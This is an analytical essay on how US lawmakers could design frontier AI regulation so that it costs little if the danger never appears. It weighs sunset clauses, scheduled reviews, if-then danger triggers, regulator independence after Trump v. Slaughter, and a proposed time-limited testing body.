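By mid-November 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. Policy Soup's *H.R. 9925* (2026) lists a bill that appears to be the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July and still in committee. Industry, civil society and labour groups had opposed its predecessor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The contrast between that opposition and the praise for Hassabis's plan fits Peltzman's view that industries often resist new regulation but try to shape how it operates.

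Other bills would establish the existing centre in law. A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) keeps the centre's agreements with developers voluntary. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* describes a similar effort with sponsors from both parties. Statutory agencies tend to last longer, so either bill could make the centre more durable without giving it power over releases.

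States have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that concentrate on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These duties do not require developers to obtain a licence.

The Cato Institute's main objection to this arrangement is that rules may differ from state to state. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell's framework, Londoño (2026) argues that a federal law would help consumers and companies only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The complaint is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much the laws differ, since three laws that require similar reports are much cheaper to follow than three separate licensing systems.

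Cato is friendlier to voluntary measures. Londoño calls the September pact "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. After the November elections, Londoño warned in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that some members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed regulation. Trump could veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

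## Can design limit the cost of being wrong?

None of the American proposals has passed, so legislators can still try to limit what an AI regulator would cost if the danger never appears. Pindyck found that early action is more attractive when most of its cost is recoverable. Legislators could give the regulator an end date, withhold powers until it needs them, or schedule reviews of its rules, but each could weaken a regulator that turns out to be necessary.

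### Do sunset clauses close agencies?

A sunset clause ends a law or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Most agencies, by contrast, continue if legislators do nothing.

More than half of the American states passed sunset laws after 1976, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission. But the political scientist Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that a dozen of the 36 states with such laws had repealed or suspended them.

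Texas has kept its sunset system since 1977. A 12-member commission reviews more than 150 agencies every 12 years, and most of them close automatically unless the legislature votes to keep them (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, 2008). The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews so far. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, or 7% of those reviewed. It abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their work.

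At one review every 12 years, 7% is about 0.6% a year, no higher than the earlier rough estimate of 0.9% a year for how often the work of federal agencies ends. The true Texas rate may be somewhat higher, because some reviews were less than 12 years apart.

The earlier cost formula shows how little such a clause might save. A regulator that costs $100 million in its first year, with 2% growth, a 3% discount rate and a 1.5% termination rate, has an expected total cost of $4 billion. If the legislature must also renew it every 12 years, and does so with probability *q*, then

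expected total cost = *A* / (1 − *q* × e^(−12*k*))

where *A* is the expected cost of one 12-year term, about $1.04 billion, and *k* is *r* + *h* − *g*, or 2.5%.

| Chance of renewal at each review | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| 100% | $4.0 billion |
| 93%, as in Texas | $3.3 billion |
| 50% | $1.6 billion |
| 0% | $1.0 billion |

The reviews have also led Texas to relax rules without closing the agencies responsible. In two recent sessions, legislators eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit in low-risk fields, including those for guard dog trainers. After a review in 2018–19, they cut the number of alcohol licences and permits from 75 to 36. But until that review, the alcohol laws had hardly changed since 1935, despite four decades of sunset reviews.

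The commission itself estimates that its work has produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it. That averages less than $30 million a year, in a state that now spends more than $150 billion annually.

Renewal bills also give lobbyists an opportunity. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests have used these "must pass" bills to make government larger. Politicians can also use the bills as leverage. In 2017 the legislature adjourned without renewing the board that licenses doctors, amid a dispute over unrelated bills, and the governor had to call a special session.

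### How a chemical security programme ended

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began regulating chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. By 2023 it had classified about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. The high-risk facilities had to meet 18 security standards but could choose how.

The programme's legal authority was due to expire in July 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. But Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate just before its recess, and the authority lapsed on 28 July.

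Paul argued that the rules kept small companies out of the industry and duplicated other federal programmes. He had some evidence of duplication. *Chemical Security* (2021), a Government Accountability Office report, found that at least 550 of 3,300 regulated facilities, or 16%, were also subject to other federal programmes. This overlap was a reason to simplify the rules for those facilities, but a weak reason to end them for all the others.

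The programme's managers could not show how much good it had done. In 2013 they had a backlog of security plans that would have taken seven to nine years to review, though GAO reported that they later cleared it. In 2018 GAO found that the department did not evaluate how much its inspections reduced plants' vulnerability. The sunset clause forced Congress to decide whether to keep the programme, but nobody had collected the evidence it needed to decide well.

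Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, argued for restoring the programme, which she ran. Her staff had inspected about 160 sites a month, and more than a third of the inspections found security gaps. They had also checked about 9,000 names a month against a terrorist watchlist. The checks had identified more than ten people with possible terrorist ties since they began, and Murray thought they would probably have found another in the four months after the lapse. If they found ten people in about eight years, or roughly one every nine or ten months, the chance of finding one in four months would be only about a third. The recent rate may have been higher, but a watchlist match does not show that an attack was prevented.

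GAO's *Chemical Security*, a follow-up report from September 2026, found that officials had still not assessed how the lapse affected security and no longer kept the old inspection data in a form that the auditors could readily review. Plant owners most missed the watchlist checks, which had cost the government only about $500,000 a year.

Ending the programme did not immediately end spending on staff. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that about 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary programme. The agency still had 214 people supporting chemical security in fiscal year 2024. That number fell to 52 the next year, after staff cuts in 2025.

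The regulated companies wanted the rules back. Their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, praised the programme's flexibility and record in *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism*. Its members may have valued the protection, but they had also already paid to comply, and without the rules new competitors would not have to.

### How a temporary nuclear law became lasting

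The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much nuclear companies must pay after an accident and arranges compensation for victims. According to U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress originally authorised the government to cover companies' liability for only ten years, then extended the law in 1965, 1975 and 1988. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) describes a 20-year extension in 2005 and a 2024 extension to the end of 2065, 108 years after the Act passed.

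The Department of Energy's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021) lists lapses in the law in 1987–88 and between 2002 and 2006. But Congress often renewed it early, because companies planning a reactor needed to know their liability years in advance.

The law's expiry dates gave Congress occasions to improve it, though they did not end it. In the mid-1970s, taxpayers were still liable for $435 million of the $560 million available for victims. Congress gradually shifted that liability to the industry. According to the Congressional Research Service, each site must now carry $500 million of private insurance, and if damages exceed that, the owner of each large reactor may have to contribute up to about $158 million. Across about 94 reactors, that comes to roughly $15 billion.

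The two laws probably met different fates because companies needed the liability law more than the security programme. A utility might not order a reactor without the liability law, whereas a chemical plant could keep operating without the security programme and spend less on guards. If this pattern is general, sunset clauses are most likely to end the safeguards that companies can do without, whether or not the public needs them. At the Texas closure rate of 7% a review, a useful regulator would have about a 20% chance of closing within three reviews.

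Congress can avoid both outcomes for a while with short extensions. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a package that moved the law's expiry date to 11 December. Repeated short extensions keep a safeguard in force, but companies cannot plan around them and Congress never has to examine whether the safeguard works.

### Building capacity before granting powers

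To limit the cost of being wrong, Winter and Bullock would give officials information and expertise before giving them power over products. They distinguish transparency duties, which make developers publish information so that anyone can check it, from reporting duties, which make developers send it to the government in confidence. Confidential reporting suits trade secrets and details that might help an attacker.

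Winter and Bullock also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects only certain employees, such as those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. A proposed federal law would protect people who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger even if their employer has broken no law. Other measures include faster hiring, a reserve of private experts for emergencies, and public money for independent testing. Audits would follow once the reporting rules worked.

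They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents. This limits the harm from a bad government, but it means officials might discover a dangerous model and have no lawful way to stop it.

Bullock (2026) responds to the worry that officials will look for reasons to use new powers. He concedes that he cannot promise nobody will abuse them, but argues that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may prefer a government that knows how to regulate narrowly.

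Events so far partly support his reply. The British institute has tested models since 2023 without acquiring power over their release. The American controls of June 2026 came from export law, not the government's testing centre, so keeping that centre weak did not prevent heavy intervention. However, the pressure to intervene came from the White House, which Winter and Bullock's plan relies on to restrain overzealous officials.

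### Rules that wait for a danger sign

A legislature can also pass a rule that takes effect only when a specified warning sign appears, which Winter and Bullock call an "if-then commitment". For example, a law could require much stricter security once an AI model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. If no model ever gains that ability, the law costs society little beyond the testing.

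The difficult decision is who judges whether the sign has appeared. Developers know their models best, and the leading ones publish frameworks naming the abilities that would stop a launch. They sometimes act on weak evidence. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. But developers can also change the thresholds they set. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

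A government official may fear blame for a disaster, or face political pressure to find a danger or ignore one, even with no product to sell. Requiring an official and an independent evaluator to agree would reduce both problems but slow the response.

Companies could avoid finding a danger sign by not testing for the ability at all, or by testing a model without the tools that make it most capable. If the rule covered only public releases, they could also keep using a dangerous model internally. A law could close these gaps by requiring regular tests by outsiders and covering internal use, but it would then cost more even when no danger appeared.

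Tests can also be wrong. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Only about 15% of the flagged models would be dangerous. A positive result should therefore lead first to a short delay and better tests, not a permanent ban.

A fixed threshold for regulation can miss new dangers, while one that officials can change lets them expand the mandate without a vote. SB 1047's fixed $100 million threshold became outdated within months. Earlier versions of the bill had a definition that officials could update more easily, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed amount to reassure start-ups.

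The rule should also state what evidence would end it, such as a run of harmless experiments like the one that led the NIH to relax its rules on recombinant DNA.

### Do agencies revise their own rules?

Scheduled review is gentler than a sunset clause, because the rule stays in force unless officials decide to change it. Since 1980, American agencies have had to review a rule within ten years of issuing it if it significantly affects many small businesses. In 2007 GAO examined more than 1,300 reviews by nine agencies. Reviews required by law usually led to no change, while voluntary ones led to changes more often.

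A 2014 GAO study found that more than 90% of the reviews that agencies had completed under an order from President Obama led them to revise, clarify or remove text. But agencies chose which rules to review, and a clarification may save companies very little.

Other evidence suggests that agencies leave most old rules unchanged. The Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2020 that 85% of its regulations from before 1990 had never been edited. In January 2021 the department adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them. The next administration withdrew that rule in 2022, before it took effect.

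Failing to review rules and guidance can weaken protection as well as keep unnecessary requirements in place. Defense Daily's *DHS Needs To Review Cyber Security Guidance For Chemical Facilities, GAO Says* reported that the chemical security programme had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for ten years. Since agencies have little reason to criticise their own work, a review is more likely to have an effect if an outside body conducts it and the legislature must vote on the result.

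### Independence or reversibility?

If politicians can easily close a regulator, they can also easily threaten it. Protecting its leaders from dismissal makes it harder for a president to influence a test result, but Lewis found that agencies insulated from the president also tend to last longer.

American legislators now have less choice about whether to protect regulators from dismissal. President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed it.

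The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that executive power includes making binding rules for companies, deciding cases against them and suing them on the government's behalf. An AI commission that did these things would probably fall under the ruling. The Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day. It also left open the possibility of protection for bodies that exercise no executive power, but did not fully define what that means.

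The ruling makes an agency's leaders easier to replace, but Congress may find it harder to take back the agency's powers. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced powers he now controls.

Congress can still require a minimum number of commissioners to take part in a decision, or a large majority of them to support it. These rules could give the minority party some influence, but they would be risky under approval regulation. If the Senate refused to confirm commissioners, the agency might be unable to approve anything.

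Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes that the United States should not rely on a federal AI agency. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he proposes an independent board that writes safety standards, with auditors who check whether each laboratory follows them. He argues that AI companies already have internal safety procedures, but nobody independent verifies that they follow them.

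His model is international accounting. Professional bodies set up a standards committee in London in 1973, which he describes as a club for its first quarter-century. After pressure from the SEC, a new board replaced it in 2001. Its full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

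Unlike FINRA, which can punish brokers, such a board would only write rules. This makes it less dependent on a president, but someone else must still enforce them. Accounting standards matter largely because governments and stock exchanges require companies to follow them, and the president can probably now dismiss the leaders of the SEC, which enforces those standards in the United States.

The board's independence also has limits. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European officials pressed it to relax a rule that forced banks to report losses, and it did so within days, skipping its normal consultation. Creating a properly independent board can also take a long time, and it took the profession 28 years. Auditors can check much more easily whether a laboratory followed a test procedure than whether the test would detect a catastrophic danger.

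A private standard may also be hard to reverse. No legislature votes on the budget of the body that sets it, and once many countries have adopted the standard, they must either change it together or accept having different rules.

### A small testing body

Suppose Congress wants to test frontier AI models without creating a permanent licensing agency. It could set up a testing body and fund it at $50 million a year for six years, which would cost taxpayers at most $300 million. The body would test models and publish its findings, except for dangerous details. The Commerce Department would enforce developers' duty to give the body access. It could also delay a release for up to 30 days if the body and an outside evaluator both found a danger sign listed in the law.

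| Feature | Cost it limits | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Public spending | The body cannot expand quickly in an emergency |
| Release allowed by default | Forgone benefits while officials are slow or short of staff | A dangerous model may be released before testing finishes |
| Delay of at most 30 days | Loss from each mistaken warning | Developers may need longer to fix a real danger |
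| Danger signs set by statute | Mandate growth | Officials cannot act on a danger that nobody listed |
| Outside review in year four | Survival without evidence of value | Staff spend time on the review, and may neglect rare dangers that produce few findings |
| Closure after six years, with one extra year if Congress has not voted | Indefinite survival | A useful body may close, and experts may avoid a temporary job |

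The extra year would cost another $50 million but would reduce the chance of an accidental lapse like the one in chemical security. The law should also require the body to preserve its data so that a successor could use it. Separating testing from enforcement would leave the body with no power over companies, which might allow Congress to protect its director from dismissal, though courts have not settled whether that would be enough.

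The power to delay releases could easily cost more than the body's budget. If officials wrongly delayed one model a year by 30 days, and each day cost society $10 million in forgone benefits, the loss over six years would be $1.8 billion. Suppose the danger has a 5% chance of being real and would do $1 trillion of harm. The power to delay would then be worth having only if it prevented more than an additional 3.6% of that harm.
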